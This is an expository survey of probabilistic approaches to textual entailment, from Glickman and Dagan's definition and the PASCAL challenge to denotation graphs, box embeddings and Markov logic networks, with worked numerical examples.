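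Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015) note in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* that even two conditional probabilities of exactly 1 do not guarantee that the conclusion is probable if a premise can have a probability of zero. For example, somebody picks a number between 0 and 1 at random. Given that the number is exactly one half, it is certainly between 0 and 1. Given that it is between 0 and 1, the probability that it is *not* exactly one half is 1. But given that it is exactly one half, the probability that it is not is 0.

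Adding detail to a premise can make the hypothesis much less likely, as when adding "it is a penguin" to "it is a bird" lowers the probability of flight from 0.95 to 0. A detail that the premise already makes likely can't lower the probability as much. If the original premise gives the hypothesis a probability of x and the added detail a probability of y, then the longer premise gives the hypothesis a probability of at least (x + y − 1)/y, whenever x + y is greater than 1. For a detail that 90% of birds share, the probability of flight is at least 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94. Only 1% of birds are penguins, so x + y is 0.96 and the bound does not apply.

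People's judgements of similarity aren't reliably transitive either. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

Inference along a chain of texts is more reliable when the conditional probabilities are high in both directions. For example, we might want to know P(Z | X) when a third text, Y, is similar to both X and Z.

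1. Z is at least as probable as "Y and Z", so P(Z | X) ≥ P(Y | X) − P(Y and not Z | X).
2. The worlds in which X and Y are true and Z is false are among those in which Y is true and Z is false. Therefore P(Y and not Z | X) ≤ P(Y and not Z) / P(X) = (1 − P(Z | Y)) × P(Y) / P(X).
3. By the rule about priors, P(Y) / P(X) = P(Y | X) / P(X | Y).
4. Putting these together gives P(Z | X) ≥ P(Y | X) × [1 − (1 − P(Z | Y)) / P(X | Y)].

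If all the links are 0.9, the result is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1/0.9) = 0.8, and higher links can only raise it. The guarantee doesn't apply to the penguin because the link back is 0.01, the probability that a bird is a penguin.

Thöne, Güntzer and Kießling (2013) prove in *Towards Precision of Probabilistic Bounds Propagation* that no higher guarantee is possible. For example, suppose X is true in scenes 1 to 10, Y in scenes 2 to 11 and Z in scenes 3 to 12, all equally likely. Neighbouring statements share nine of their ten scenes, so every link is 0.9. X and Z share eight, so the probability of Z given X is 0.8, exactly the guaranteed minimum. If X gave no information about Z beyond what Y gives, the guarantee would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two-way links guarantee almost as much, 0.8, without that assumption, which is often false.

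Each further text lowers the guarantee by another 0.1. If the scenes keep shifting by one, the eleventh statement is true in scenes 11 to 20 and shares none with the first. A program that groups answers by meaning can therefore put contradictory answers in the same group if it compares each answer only with its neighbour.

### Correcting for the prior

Statements that are almost always true get high similarity scores even when they are independent. Suppose it is daytime in 900 of 1,000 scenes, someone is standing in 900, and the two are independent, so that both are true in 810. Each statement has a probability of 0.9 given the other, so the minimum and all three means are also 0.9. The Jaccard index is 810/990, or about 0.82. This pair scores far higher than the girl and the child on every symmetric measure in the table.

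The objection has less force for long, detailed texts, whose priors are tiny. It matters most for short and vague claims, and there one can compare P(A | B) with P(A), which tests for an increase in probability instead of a high one. The ratio

P(A | B) / P(A) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

is called the lift. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information. A lift of 1 means that the premise makes no difference, which is the result for the daytime and the standing person. Given the girl on the beach, the lift is 5 for a child playing, 2 for soccer and 0.75 for shoes, so the shoes are now in last place.

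But lift is symmetric, so it can't show which statement entails the other. It also favours rare statements. If B entails a statement with a prior of 0.8, the lift is only 1.25, while a statement whose probability B raises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a lift of 10 and is still almost certainly false. If two statements are each true in only one scene out of 1,000, and it is the same scene, their lift is 1,000, even though the overlap may be a coincidence.

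To keep the direction, one can subtract the prior and rescale the difference. If the premise raises the probability, the score is

(P(A | B) − P(A)) / (1 − P(A)),

the share of the remaining doubt that the premise removes. If the premise lowers the probability, one divides by P(A) instead. Entailment then scores 1, independence 0 and contradiction −1, whatever the prior. The child scores 1, the soccer 0.05 and the shoes −0.25. In the reverse direction, from a child playing to a girl on a beach, the score is only 0.08.

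Two of Mu's examples show the benefit of rescaling. "Pat is human" gives "Pat is right-handed" a probability of 0.9 because most people are right-handed. A text that wrongly states that 90% of humans are *left*-handed, and adds that Pat is human, also gives "Pat is left-handed" a probability of 0.9. If the priors are 0.9 for right-handed and 0.1 for left-handed, the rescaled score is 0 in the first case and 0.89 in the second, because only the second text raises the probability above its prior. However, the score is sensitive to small errors when the prior is high. With a prior of 0.99, an estimate of 0.995 instead of 0.99 moves the score from 0 to 0.5.

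All these corrections need the prior itself, but the two directional scores determine only the ratio of the priors. Suppose somebody adds 9,000 photographs of empty landscapes to the 1,000 scenes. The new photographs contain no people or shoes, so P(shoes | girl on the beach) is still 0.6 and the reverse is still 0.015. But the prior of the shoes falls from 0.8 to 0.08, so the lift rises from 0.75 to 7.5. The girl on the beach is evidence against shoes in the original collection but strong evidence for them in the larger one, because a photograph with a person in it is more likely to contain shoes than one of an empty landscape.

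## The first probabilistic definition of textual entailment and its critics

When several news agencies report the same event, a program that merges their reports can drop any paragraph that another paragraph entails. Monz and de Rijke (2001), in *Light-Weight Entailment Checking for Computational Semantics*, proposed a score for this that uses neither grammar nor logic, only words. Each word has a weight of log(N/n), where N is the number of paragraphs about the event and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every paragraph therefore weighs nothing, and rare words weigh the most. For a premise B and a hypothesis A,

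score(B, A) = (weight of the words in A that also occur in B) / (weight of all the words in A).

Apart from the weights, this is the word-overlap score from information retrieval, with the hypothesis as the query and the premise as the document. The score depends on which text is the premise. For two paragraphs about a plane crash in Taiwan, it was 0.52 when the Associated Press paragraph was the premise and 0.08 when the Reuters paragraph was.

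To test the score, one person judged 12,083 ordered pairs of paragraphs and found full entailment in 89 and partial entailment in 501. With a threshold of 0.2, the score identified 48% of these pairs, and 33% of the pairs it selected were correct. Random selection would have been correct about 5% of the time, so the score was well above chance but far from reliable. It is also not transitive. In one chain of three paragraphs, the two adjacent pairs scored 0.63 and 0.32, both above the threshold, but the first and last paragraphs scored only 0.16. Monz and de Rijke wondered whether they had measured entailment or only a shared topic.

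### The 2005 challenge

The first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, run by the European research network PASCAL, gave researchers a common test for such programs. According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), annotators collected pairs from seven applications. For question answering, for example, they took the question "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a retrieved sentence that mentions Israel's prime minister, Ariel Sharon. They then turned the question and its answer into the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". A second annotator judged each pair without seeing its original context, and agreed with the first on about 80% of them. The organisers discarded the other 20% and a further 13% that looked controversial. This left 567 pairs for development and 800 for the test, half of them entailments.

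Sixteen groups entered programs, and most scored between 50% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Five programs used logical provers, yet some of the best results came from programs that did little more than compare words. Researchers at Microsoft worked out by hand that a perfect analysis of grammar could settle 37% of the test pairs, or 49% with a thesaurus. The rest required something else, such as knowledge of the world or a judgement about what is likely.

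### Texts with hidden truth values

Glickman and Dagan offered a definition of entailment that covers such judgements. They imagine a source that produces texts. Whenever the source writes a text t, it also fixes a possible world. Readers see the text but not the world. If Trₕ = 1 means that hypothesis h is true in the hidden world, then t probabilistically entails h when

P(Trₕ = 1 | t) > P(Trₕ = 1).

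For a pair that passes this test, P(Trₕ = 1 | t) is the confidence that h is true. Glickman and Dagan expect that most applications will also require it to be high.

The hidden worlds need not match the real one. "Paris is the capital of France" can have a prior probability below 1, because it may be false in the world that accompanies a text about something else. If the hidden worlds had to match the real one, no text could raise the probability of a well-known fact, so no text could entail one. Tautologies do have a prior of 1, so no text entails them under this definition, although every text entails them in classical logic.

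Many hypotheses can be true in the same world, so their probabilities given one text don't add up to 1. The only probabilities that do are those of a single hypothesis being true and being false. Glickman and Dagan left texts that make a hypothesis less likely for later work, so their definition does not distinguish contradictions from irrelevant texts.

### The text as written and the text as true

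P(Trₕ = 1 | t) is conditioned on the source having written the text, not on the text being true. Glickman and Dagan illustrate the difference with the text "His father was born in Italy" and the hypothesis "He was born in Italy". Most people whose father was born in Italy were born there too. But writers seldom mention the father's birthplace when the person was also born in Italy, since readers would assume it. From a web search, Glickman and Dagan concluded that most people whose father is mentioned as having been born in Italy were themselves born elsewhere.

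Suppose that 1,000 people have fathers who were born in Italy, and that 900 of the 1,000 were born there themselves. Writers mention the father's birthplace for 10 of these 900 and for 40 of the other 100. Then

- P(born in Italy | father born in Italy) = 900/1,000 = 0.9,
- P(born in Italy | a text says that the father was born in Italy) = 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2.

Every text in this example is true. The probabilities differ only because of what writers choose to mention.

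Glickman and Dagan conclude that the text does not entail the hypothesis, but this doesn't follow from their definition, under which 0.2 should be compared with the prior rather than with one half. If fewer than a fifth of the people in the source's texts were born in Italy, the text raises the probability of the hypothesis and therefore entails it, though with low confidence. To reject the pair, they would also need a threshold for the confidence.

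### A formula for words

Nobody can observe the hidden worlds, so Glickman and Dagan make four simplifying assumptions to estimate the probabilities from ordinary documents:

- A hypothesis is true exactly when each of its content words is "true". The word "book", for instance, might count as true if one can infer from the text that a book exists.
- The words of the hypothesis are true or false independently of one another.
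- For each word of the hypothesis, only the single word of the text that supports it best matters.
- A word is true in a document's world if it occurs in the document, and false otherwise.

Together these assumptions give

P(Trₕ = 1 | t) = ∏ᵤ maxᵥ n(u, v) / n(v),

where u runs through the words of the hypothesis and v through the words of the text. n(v) is the number of documents that contain v, and n(u, v) is the number that contain both words.

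One of their own examples pairs the text "Harry's birthplace is Iowa" with the hypothesis "Harry was born in Iowa". The calculation below uses invented counts for a collection of a million documents.

1. "Harry" and "Iowa" occur in the text, so each contributes a factor of 1.
2. "Born" occurs in 600 of the 1,000 documents with "birthplace", in 3,000 of the 20,000 with "Harry" and in 1,000 of the 10,000 with "Iowa". The ratios are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.1, and the largest is 0.6.
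3. The estimate is 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.
4. If "born" occurs in 50,000 documents altogether, the prior of the hypothesis is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The text therefore entails the hypothesis, with a confidence of 0.6.

In the other direction, the best support for "birthplace" comes from "born", with a ratio of 600/50,000 = 0.012, assuming neither "Harry" nor "Iowa" gives a higher one. The two sentences mean the same thing, but one direction scores 50 times higher because "born" is 50 times more common than "birthplace". Negation is a worse problem. Given the text "Harry was not born in Iowa", the hypothesis "Harry was born in Iowa" gets a probability of 1, because the text contains every word of the hypothesis and extra words in the text can never lower a maximum.

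### Results

For the challenge, Glickman and Dagan, together with Moshe Koppel, took their counts from the search engine AltaVista and scored 59%. No program that judged all 800 pairs did better. Monz and de Rijke's score reached 56%. According to the PASCAL proceedings, the formula scored 83% on pairs from news stories about the same event but only 49%, no better than chance, on question answering. The threshold that had worked best on the development pairs was 0.005, so if the formula's output were a real probability, a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true would have counted as entailed. High confidence tended to go with wrong answers, because the annotators had happened to pick more non-entailments among the pairs that shared most of their words.

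A second test used Reuters news. For each of 50 hypotheses, a search collected paragraphs that contained related words but not all of the hypothesis's own words. Judges then read each method's top 20 paragraphs. On average, the share that entailed the hypothesis was 0.647 for the formula, 0.568 for Monz and de Rijke's score and 0.464 for a baseline that treated all paragraphs as equally good. The formula is thus better at ranking texts than at estimating the probability that they entail a hypothesis.

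Glickman, Dagan and Koppel (2005), in *A Probabilistic Classification Approach for Lexical Textual Entailment*, treated every word of the text as evidence and used the definition as the decision rule, accepting a pair whenever the text raised the probability of the hypothesis. The program agreed with the judges on 70% of another set of Reuters pairs, 48% of which were entailments. It wrongly took a report that interest rates were unchanged to entail that the Federal Reserve had raised them, and a report of 250,000 new jobs to entail job cuts. In this model, a word is "true" if it occurs nearby, and such reports probably do make words like "raise" and "cut" more likely to occur.

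Grammar helps with some of these mistakes. In *Definition and Analysis of Intermediate Entailment Levels*, Bar-Haim, Szpektor and Glickman (2005) annotated a sample of the challenge pairs by hand and found that words and syntax together approximate entailment better than words alone. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) reports that word overlap alone reached 60% in the second challenge, a year later. The best program reached 75% by adding a parser, paraphrases from the web and other resources.

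### Linguistic knowledge and world knowledge

Glickman and Dagan do not separate inferences based on word meaning, such as from murdering to killing, from those based on facts, such as from living in Paris to living in France. Applications need both, and Glickman and Dagan saw no clear boundary between them. In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) wanted the two kinds separated. They thought a test of language understanding should cover what authors commit themselves to by their choice of words, and they recognised three kinds of commitment.

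- Entailment: an author who writes "Ames was a clever spy" is committed to Ames being a spy.
- Conventional implicature, which the wording takes for granted: "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commits its author to Bush being right.
- Conversational implicature, which rests on the assumption that a cooperative author says as much as she knows: if Sue says that she has four children, we conclude that she has no more than four. Unlike the other two, she can cancel this implication without contradicting herself.

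World knowledge would come in only if it is common and stable, such as the calendar or the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq.

By this standard, several of the challenge's official answers were wrong. One premise reports a statement, attributed to al Qaida, claiming that the group had kidnapped an American in Riyadh. The annotators accepted the kidnapping as fact. Zaenen and colleagues replied that trusting an author does not mean trusting everyone the author quotes. They also found the annotators inconsistent about background knowledge, since one pair required readers to know that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is a disease, while another did not let them use the knowledge that "Teen Spirit" refers to a song by Nirvana. They proposed adding made-up pairs designed around the kinds of inference they had listed to the test.

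In a follow-up, *Computing relative polarity for textual inference*, Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen built a program for one family of such inferences. It looks up what each verb implies in positive and negative contexts, working inward from the outermost verb. In "Ed didn't manage to remember to open the door", Ed did not manage to remember, so he did not remember, so he did not open the door. The word formula would give "Ed opened the door" a probability of 1 if it treated "open" and "opened" as the same word. Nairn and colleagues left out conclusions that a reader may merely feel entitled to draw. "Ed did not refuse to participate" suggests that he took part, but the writer could add that he wasn't even eligible.

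Manning (2006), in *Robust Textual Inference*, took the opposite view, that a program should draw the conclusions a human would draw from a text, using whatever common sense that requires. Later work supports Manning's view of how people read. de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, in *Did It Happen?*, found that context and world knowledge play a significant role in whether readers take an event in a text to have happened, so word meanings alone do not settle it.

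In terms of probability, the dispute is about the background knowledge K in P(A | B and K). Zaenen and her colleagues include only the language and a few shared facts in K, while Manning includes whatever an ordinary reader knows. The organisers of the challenges stayed close to Manning's position. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces the guidelines for the second challenge, which let annotators assume that a country's president is one of its citizens. This broader K suits applications better, since people who ask questions seldom care which kind of knowledge the answer requires.

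The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because "what an ordinary reader knows" has no sharp limits. Three teams independently judged some or all of the first challenge's data and matched the official answers in 91% to 96% of cases, but the organisers had already removed a third of the pairs, including every pair on which their own annotators disagreed.

### Definitions and counterexamples

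Korman and colleagues tested definitions of textual entailment as philosophers do, by looking for counterexamples. They began with four definitions from logic.

- *Material implication*: the premise is false or the hypothesis is true. "Albany is the capital of New York" would then entail "Austin is the capital of Texas", simply because Austin is the capital.
- *Strict implication*: the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. A premise that contradicts itself would entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas.
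- *Relevant implication*: the premise strictly implies the hypothesis, and the deduction makes use of the premise. A set of mathematical axioms would entail every theorem that follows from it, including theorems that nobody has proved yet.
- *Doxastic implication*: nobody can believe the premise without believing the hypothesis. "There are Algerians in Paris" would not entail "There are Algerians in France", because someone might think that Paris is in Italy.

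Combining the last two definitions does not help, since the person who puts Paris in Italy is a counterexample to the combination too.

Under the standard definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the text would infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. This definition avoids these problems but has others, and Korman and colleagues repair it in four steps.

1. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer "I am reading something right now". The reader must therefore infer the hypothesis *from the text*, not from the fact of reading it.
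2. From "All your base are belong to us", readers infer that the author is not a native speaker of English. The inference must therefore start from the proposition that the text expresses, not from its wording.
3. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles has no extreme fear of bathing, but hardly any reader would think of this. It must therefore be enough that readers *would be justified* in making the inference.
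4. "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it almost certain that John lost, yet it leaves open who won. Readers must therefore be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not just that it is probable.

Under the resulting definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the proposition the hypothesis expresses from the proposition the text expresses.

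The raffle example shows how this definition differs from any threshold on conditional probability. If John has one ticket, the probability that he lost is 0.999999. A threshold high enough to exclude the inference that he lost would also exclude most of the inferences the challenge accepted. One of these was that a cardinal shot by gunmen in 1993 died that year, though he might have died of his wounds in 1994. Korman and colleagues argue that somebody wins the raffle and that we have no good reason to think it isn't John. This is plausible, but it shifts the difficulty to the word "justified", which they explain only roughly, as reasonable given what the reader knows. An annotator would still have to decide why a tiny chance of error rules out the raffle inference when a larger one is acceptable for the cardinal.

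### Context, chains and added text

Korman and colleagues also conclude that textual entailment depends on the reader. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists, but not for people who don't know that the name and the formula stand for the same compound. They therefore define entailment relative to a group of users, which amounts to choosing K for each application. This also makes the dispute between Zaenen and Manning less pressing, because the choice can differ between applications.

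They also argue that entailment is not transitive. In a long proof, each line may follow trivially from the one before, but no ordinary reader could infer the theorem from the axioms. In chains of conditional probabilities, transitivity fails because uncertainty builds up from link to link, but the proof has no uncertainty, so P(theorem | axioms) is 1. Conditional probability cannot represent the reader's failure to infer the theorem, because it treats every logical consequence of the premise as known.

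Their last conclusion is that entailment is nonmonotonic, which means that adding to a text can remove an entailment. In the children's book *The Giving Tree*, the narrator says that the tree was happy and then adds, "But not really." The example shows this for texts but less clearly for propositions, because the added words change how we understand the earlier sentence, so the longer text may not express the original proposition plus a new one. Added detail can also lower a conditional probability without changing the meaning of the earlier text. For example, learning that a bird is a penguin lowers the probability that it can fly.

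### Where justified inference and probability part ways

The pairs below, all from Korman and colleagues, show how far their verdicts differ from the probabilities given by the two ways of conditioning on a text. These probabilities are rough judgements.

| Premise and hypothesis | Probability if the premise is true | Probability if somebody wrote the premise | Entailment for Korman and colleagues |
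|---|---|---|---|
| "All your base are belong to us"; its author is not a native speaker | About the prior | High | No |
| John entered a million-ticket raffle; he lost | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | No |
| The moon is made of green cheese; it is made of cheese | 1 | Depends on the source's worlds | Yes |
| A witness puts the suspect at a friend's house and at the gym at the same time; the suspect was at the friend's house | Undefined | Depends on the witness | Yes |
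| Most passengers survived a crash; some died | Lower, since all may have survived | Higher, since the author would have written "all" | Yes |

The witness's premise cannot be true, so conditioning on its truth would mean dividing by zero. But the witness did make the statement, so one can still ask how often such a confused witness is right about the house. Korman and colleagues ask only whether the testimony contains the claim. They accept the inference without requiring anyone to believe its conclusion, as in a proof by contradiction. The moon example is similar. If the source's hidden worlds resemble ours, a text about green cheese does not support the claim that the moon is made of cheese. But Glickman and Dagan do not require those worlds to resemble ours, so the hidden world behind such a text may well have a moon made of cheese.

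The crash example creates a problem for Korman and his colleagues. They count it as an advantage of inference-based definitions that "most passengers survived" entails that some died, and they explain that the author would have said so if everyone had survived. But this inference relies on the author's choice of words, and their final definition allows only inferences from the proposition expressed, which is true even if everyone survived. Allowing readers to use the wording as evidence would make the crash example count as entailment, but it would also readmit "All your base". Zaenen and colleagues' idea of author commitment offers a way to distinguish the two, since an author who writes "most" is responsible for the suggestion that some passengers died, whereas bad grammar only reveals something about the author.

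## Probabilities from images and from logic, 2005 to 2018

Word counts are a poor substitute for the hidden worlds in Glickman and Dagan's definition. Other researchers looked for substitutes in which a program can check whether a whole statement is true. Some used photographs, and others used small situations that a program builds from logical formulas.

### Photographs as possible worlds

Young and colleagues defined the denotation of a phrase as the set of photographs it describes. Their photographs came from the website Flickr and show everyday activities. Five people described each photograph in one sentence, without knowing the people in it or the occasion.

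Full captions rarely recur, so a program shortens them in ways that should keep them true. It drops modifiers ("red shirt" becomes "shirt") and phrases about place, replaces nouns with more general ones ("poodle" becomes "dog"), and splits "man laughs while drinking" into "man laugh" and "man drink". A photograph captioned "a poodle runs on the beach" therefore also belongs to the denotation of "dog run". Young and colleagues call the resulting network a denotation graph. It links each phrase to the more specific phrases from which the program derived it. The graph has about 1.75 million phrases, of which 230,811 describe more than one photograph and 22,683 describe at least ten.

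The estimate of P(A | B) is the share of the photographs described by B that A also describes. The probability that someone who is strumming is playing the guitar is 0.846, and the probability that someone who is sitting in a classroom is listening is 0.700. The graph can connect phrases with no words in common because people describe the same photograph in different words.

Young and colleagues also used a symmetric score, the pointwise mutual information divided by −log P(A and B), which is 1 when two phrases describe exactly the same photographs. By this score, the phrases closest to "play baseball" include "tag him" and "hold bat". Word vectors, which represent words by the other words that appear near them in texts, instead give "play softball" and "play cricket", which are activities similar to baseball but not ones that a photograph of baseball shows.

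In a test of the scores, a classifier had to decide whether a short phrase fitted a photograph, given four of the photograph's five captions. The correct phrases came from the fifth caption. Using both overlap scores together, the classifier was right for 75.5% of verb phrases and 81.2% of short sentences, compared with 72.9% and 79.6% for the best results from word vectors. Conditional probability by itself did slightly worse than the symmetric score, perhaps because it does not correct for how common a phrase is. The test was looser than textual entailment. Three judges who checked a sample could infer only 55% of the correct phrases from the four captions.

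The graph estimates how often people mention A when somebody mentions B, rather than how often A is true when B is true. Glickman and Dagan illustrated this difference with fathers born in Italy. Everyone who walks up stairs ascends, yet the graph gives "ascend" a probability of only 0.32 given "walk up stair", because a photograph counts as showing an ascent only if one of its five captions mentions it. Similarly, "soccer player" has 251 photographs and "soccer game" only 119. In the invented beach scenes, 12 of the 20 girls' scenes contain shoes. If the captions mention shoes in only one of the 20, the estimate is 0.05 instead of 0.6.

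The choice of photographs also affects the probabilities, because people photograph some events, such as weddings, more often than others. The method covers only statements that a picture can show. Young and colleagues excluded negative sentences and general ones, so the graph does not include statements such as "the national language of Yemen is Arabic".

### A vector for each phrase

A phrase that is missing from the graph has no counts. Lai and Hockenmaier therefore trained a neural network to predict the probabilities of new phrases. The network turns a phrase X into a vector of 512 numbers, x₁ to x₅₁₂, none of them negative, and the probability of the phrase is

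P(X) = exp(−(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₁₂)).

The sum of the entries is thus the negative logarithm of the probability. A vector of zeros has a probability of 1, and larger entries mean a rarer phrase. For the probability that X and Y are both true, one takes the larger of the two entries in each position and applies the same formula:

P(X and Y) = exp(−(max(x₁, y₁) + … + max(x₅₁₂, y₅₁₂))).

Dividing the joint probability P(X, Y) by P(Y) gives P(X | Y). If each phrase is represented by two numbers, we can picture it as the region above and to the right of a point, including the point itself. Two such regions overlap in a region of the same shape, and each coordinate of its corner is the larger of the two phrases' values.

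Two numbers each are enough to represent the playing child (A) and the girl on the beach (B). Let A be (1.61, 0) and B be (1.61, 2.30).

1. P(A) = exp(−1.61) = 0.2 and P(B) = exp(−3.91) = 0.02, as in the 1,000 scenes.
2. The larger entries are 1.61 and 2.30, which is B's own vector, so P(A and B) = 0.02.
3. Therefore P(A | B) = 0.02/0.02 = 1 and P(B | A) = 0.02/0.2 = 0.1.

A premise strictly entails a hypothesis whenever each of its entries is at least as large as the hypothesis's entry in the same position.

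Lai and Hockenmaier trained the network on 42 million pairs of phrases from the graph and tested it on 4.6 million pairs with at least one new phrase. The correlation between predicted and counted conditional probabilities was 0.949. It was 0.920 when both phrases were new, but only 0.696 for the 3,100 pairs that contained a word absent from the training phrases. The weak result for new words is a serious limitation outside the graph, because the training phrases have only 5,263 different words, compared with 31,739 in Bowman and colleagues' caption pairs.

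The network barely separated the three labels on those caption pairs. Its median probability was 0.29 for entailment, 0.23 for neutral and 0.21 for contradiction. Lai and Hockenmaier then trained a new version on the caption pairs as well, with target probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.001 for the three labels. The medians moved to 0.72, 0.46 and 0.19. But the new version's output is no longer an estimate of a share of photographs, because 0.9 and 0.5 did not come from counts.

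Adding the predicted probability as a single extra input to an ordinary entailment classifier raised accuracy from 77.2% to 78.2% on the caption pairs and from 81.5% to 82.7% on SICK, a collection of about 10,000 sentence pairs adapted from descriptions of photographs and videos.

### Phrases that exclude each other

Given a man in a black shirt playing a guitar, the network put the probability that he is wearing a blue shirt at 0.47. More training could improve that number but could never bring it to zero. Lai and Hockenmaier prove this themselves:

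1. No entry is negative, so max(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ xᵢ + yᵢ in every position.
2. Adding up the positions, the sum of the larger entries is at most the sum of all the entries of X and Y.
3. A smaller sum means a higher probability, so P(X and Y) ≥ P(X) × P(Y).
4. Dividing by P(Y) gives P(X | Y) ≥ P(X).

Under the formula, no premise can lower the probability of a hypothesis. If the beach is empty in 100 of the 1,000 scenes, the formula gives "the beach is empty" a probability of at least 0.1, even given that a girl is playing there. For the hypothesis about shoes, it gives at least 0.8, although counting the scenes gives 0.6.

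The formula can also fail when the premise does raise the probability. The girl on the beach (B) raises the probability of soccer (C) from 0.05 to 0.1. B and C both entail A, that a child is playing, so each of their entries is at least as large as the corresponding entry of A. The larger of bᵢ and cᵢ is then at most bᵢ + cᵢ − aᵢ, and the same steps give P(B and C) ≥ P(B) × P(C) / P(A) = 0.005. The formula therefore gives a P(C | B) of at least 0.25, two and a half times the correct value.

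The correlations were high despite this because most phrases are rare. If a phrase describes one photograph in a thousand, treating it as independent of the premise gives a probability of 0.001 when the right answer is 0, and an error this small hardly affects a correlation.

Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, showed that the problem comes from the shape of the regions, not from the exponential function. All the regions extend to infinity in the same direction, so they always overlap, and the overlap is too large under any measure that treats the dimensions independently. Vilnis and colleagues gave each region an upper limit as well as a lower one in every dimension, which makes it a box. The probability of a phrase is the volume of its box, and the probability of two phrases together is the volume of the overlap,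 which is zero if the boxes do not touch.

With boxes, a single dimension is enough for the whole beach example. A box in one dimension is just an interval between 0 and 1:

| Statement | Interval | Overlap with B | Probability given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: a girl is playing on a beach | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| A: a child is playing | 0 to 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| C: a child is playing soccer | 0.018 to 0.068 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
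| D: someone is wearing shoes | 0.008 to 0.808 | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| The beach is empty | 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Boxes are harder to train. If two boxes are apart but should overlap, a small move leaves the overlap at zero, so the overlap doesn't indicate which way to move them. In such cases, Vilnis and colleagues replace the overlap with P(X) + P(Y) minus the volume of the smallest box that encloses both. This quantity rises as the boxes approach each other.

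On the photograph data, the correlations were 0.967 overall, 0.957 for new pairs and 0.900 for pairs with new words. Vilnis and colleagues used slightly different test pairs, so the last figure can't be compared directly with 0.696. When they ran Lai and Hockenmaier's program on the same pairs as their own, it reached 0.854. Most of the improvement from boxes was for small probabilities, as one would expect.

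Boxes still cannot represent some statements and combinations of statements. The region outside a box is not a box, so negated statements require a separate calculation. Also, if three boxes overlap in pairs, all three share some region, so boxes cannot represent three statements when any two can be true together but all three cannot. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cleo want to sit on a sofa for two, any two of them can have a seat, but not all three.

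### Comparing the sizes of two situations

Logical inference handles negation and exclusion easily, but it requires many facts about the world. Bos and Markert (2005), in *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference*, translated the pairs from the first PASCAL challenge into logical formulas and added facts about words and places, for example that soaring is a way of rising. Their theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, found one for only 30 of the 800 test pairs. About three quarters of those 30 were actual entailments, which was less than 6% of the entailments in the test set.

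In one of the pairs the prover missed, the premise is that four Venezuelan firefighters died when their vehicle drifted onto the shoulder of a highway and struck a parked truck. The hypothesis is that four firefighters were killed in a car accident. The prover lacked the knowledge that drifting off the road and hitting something is a car accident.

Bos and Markert therefore added a model builder, a program that looks for the smallest situation in which a set of formulas is true. For the firefighters' premise, the smallest situation has 11 members, counting people, things and events. Adding the hypothesis increases this to 12. An entailed hypothesis should add no new members, so a small increase suggests that the pair is close to an entailment.

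A classifier that used these sizes along with the proofs found 73.5% of the entailments and had an accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 52% for proofs alone. Word overlap was about as accurate, at 56.9%. The best combination reached 61.2%, more than any program in the challenge itself, but it also used information about which application each pair came from.

The increase in size compares two situations instead of measuring a share of many, so it is not a probability. It also fails for negative hypotheses. For example, "No truck was damaged" adds no people or objects to the firefighters' situation, whether or not it follows from the premise.

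### Rules with weights

Beltagy, Chau and colleagues (2013), in *Montague Meets Markov*, combined logic with probability by giving rules weights, which they derived from the similarity of word vectors. Beltagy, Roller and colleagues (2017), in *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models*, describe the full system. It uses a Markov logic network, in which worlds may break rules but become less probable when they do. The probability of a world is

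P(world) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z,

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ is the number of cases in which the rule holds in that world, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

One of the system's example rules, which has a weight of 1.5, is that ogres are grumpy. If Anna is the only individual, there are four possible worlds.

| World | Rule | exp(weight × cases) | Probability |
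|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is a grumpy ogre | holds | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Anna is an ogre but not grumpy | broken | 1 | 0.07 |
| Anna is grumpy but not an ogre | holds | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Anna is neither | holds | 4.48 | 0.31 |

The probability that Anna is grumpy given that she is an ogre is 4.48/5.48, or about 0.82. For any other target probability p, the weight should be log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.2 when p is 0.9. The rule is a material conditional, so it also holds in both worlds where Anna is not an ogre. Adding the rule therefore lowers the probability that she is an ogre from 0.5 to 0.38, although nobody has learned anything about her.

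The system finds the rules a sentence pair needs by removing what the two sentences share. For "An ogre loves a princess" and "A monster loves a princess", this leaves the rule that ogres are monsters. A classifier trained on dictionary relations and word vectors then estimates how reliable the rule is.

Beltagy and colleagues also had to change the prior probabilities of simple statements. By default, a statement such as "Anna is an ogre" has a probability of 0.5, so the more individuals there are, the more likely it is that at least one is an ogre. The premise "All princesses snore" could then give the hypothesis "There is an ogre" a high probability. They therefore made every simple statement almost certainly false unless the premise or the rules support it. That change alone would make negative hypotheses such as "No ogre snores" true by default, so they added a rule that makes these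 hypotheses false by default unless the premise supports them.

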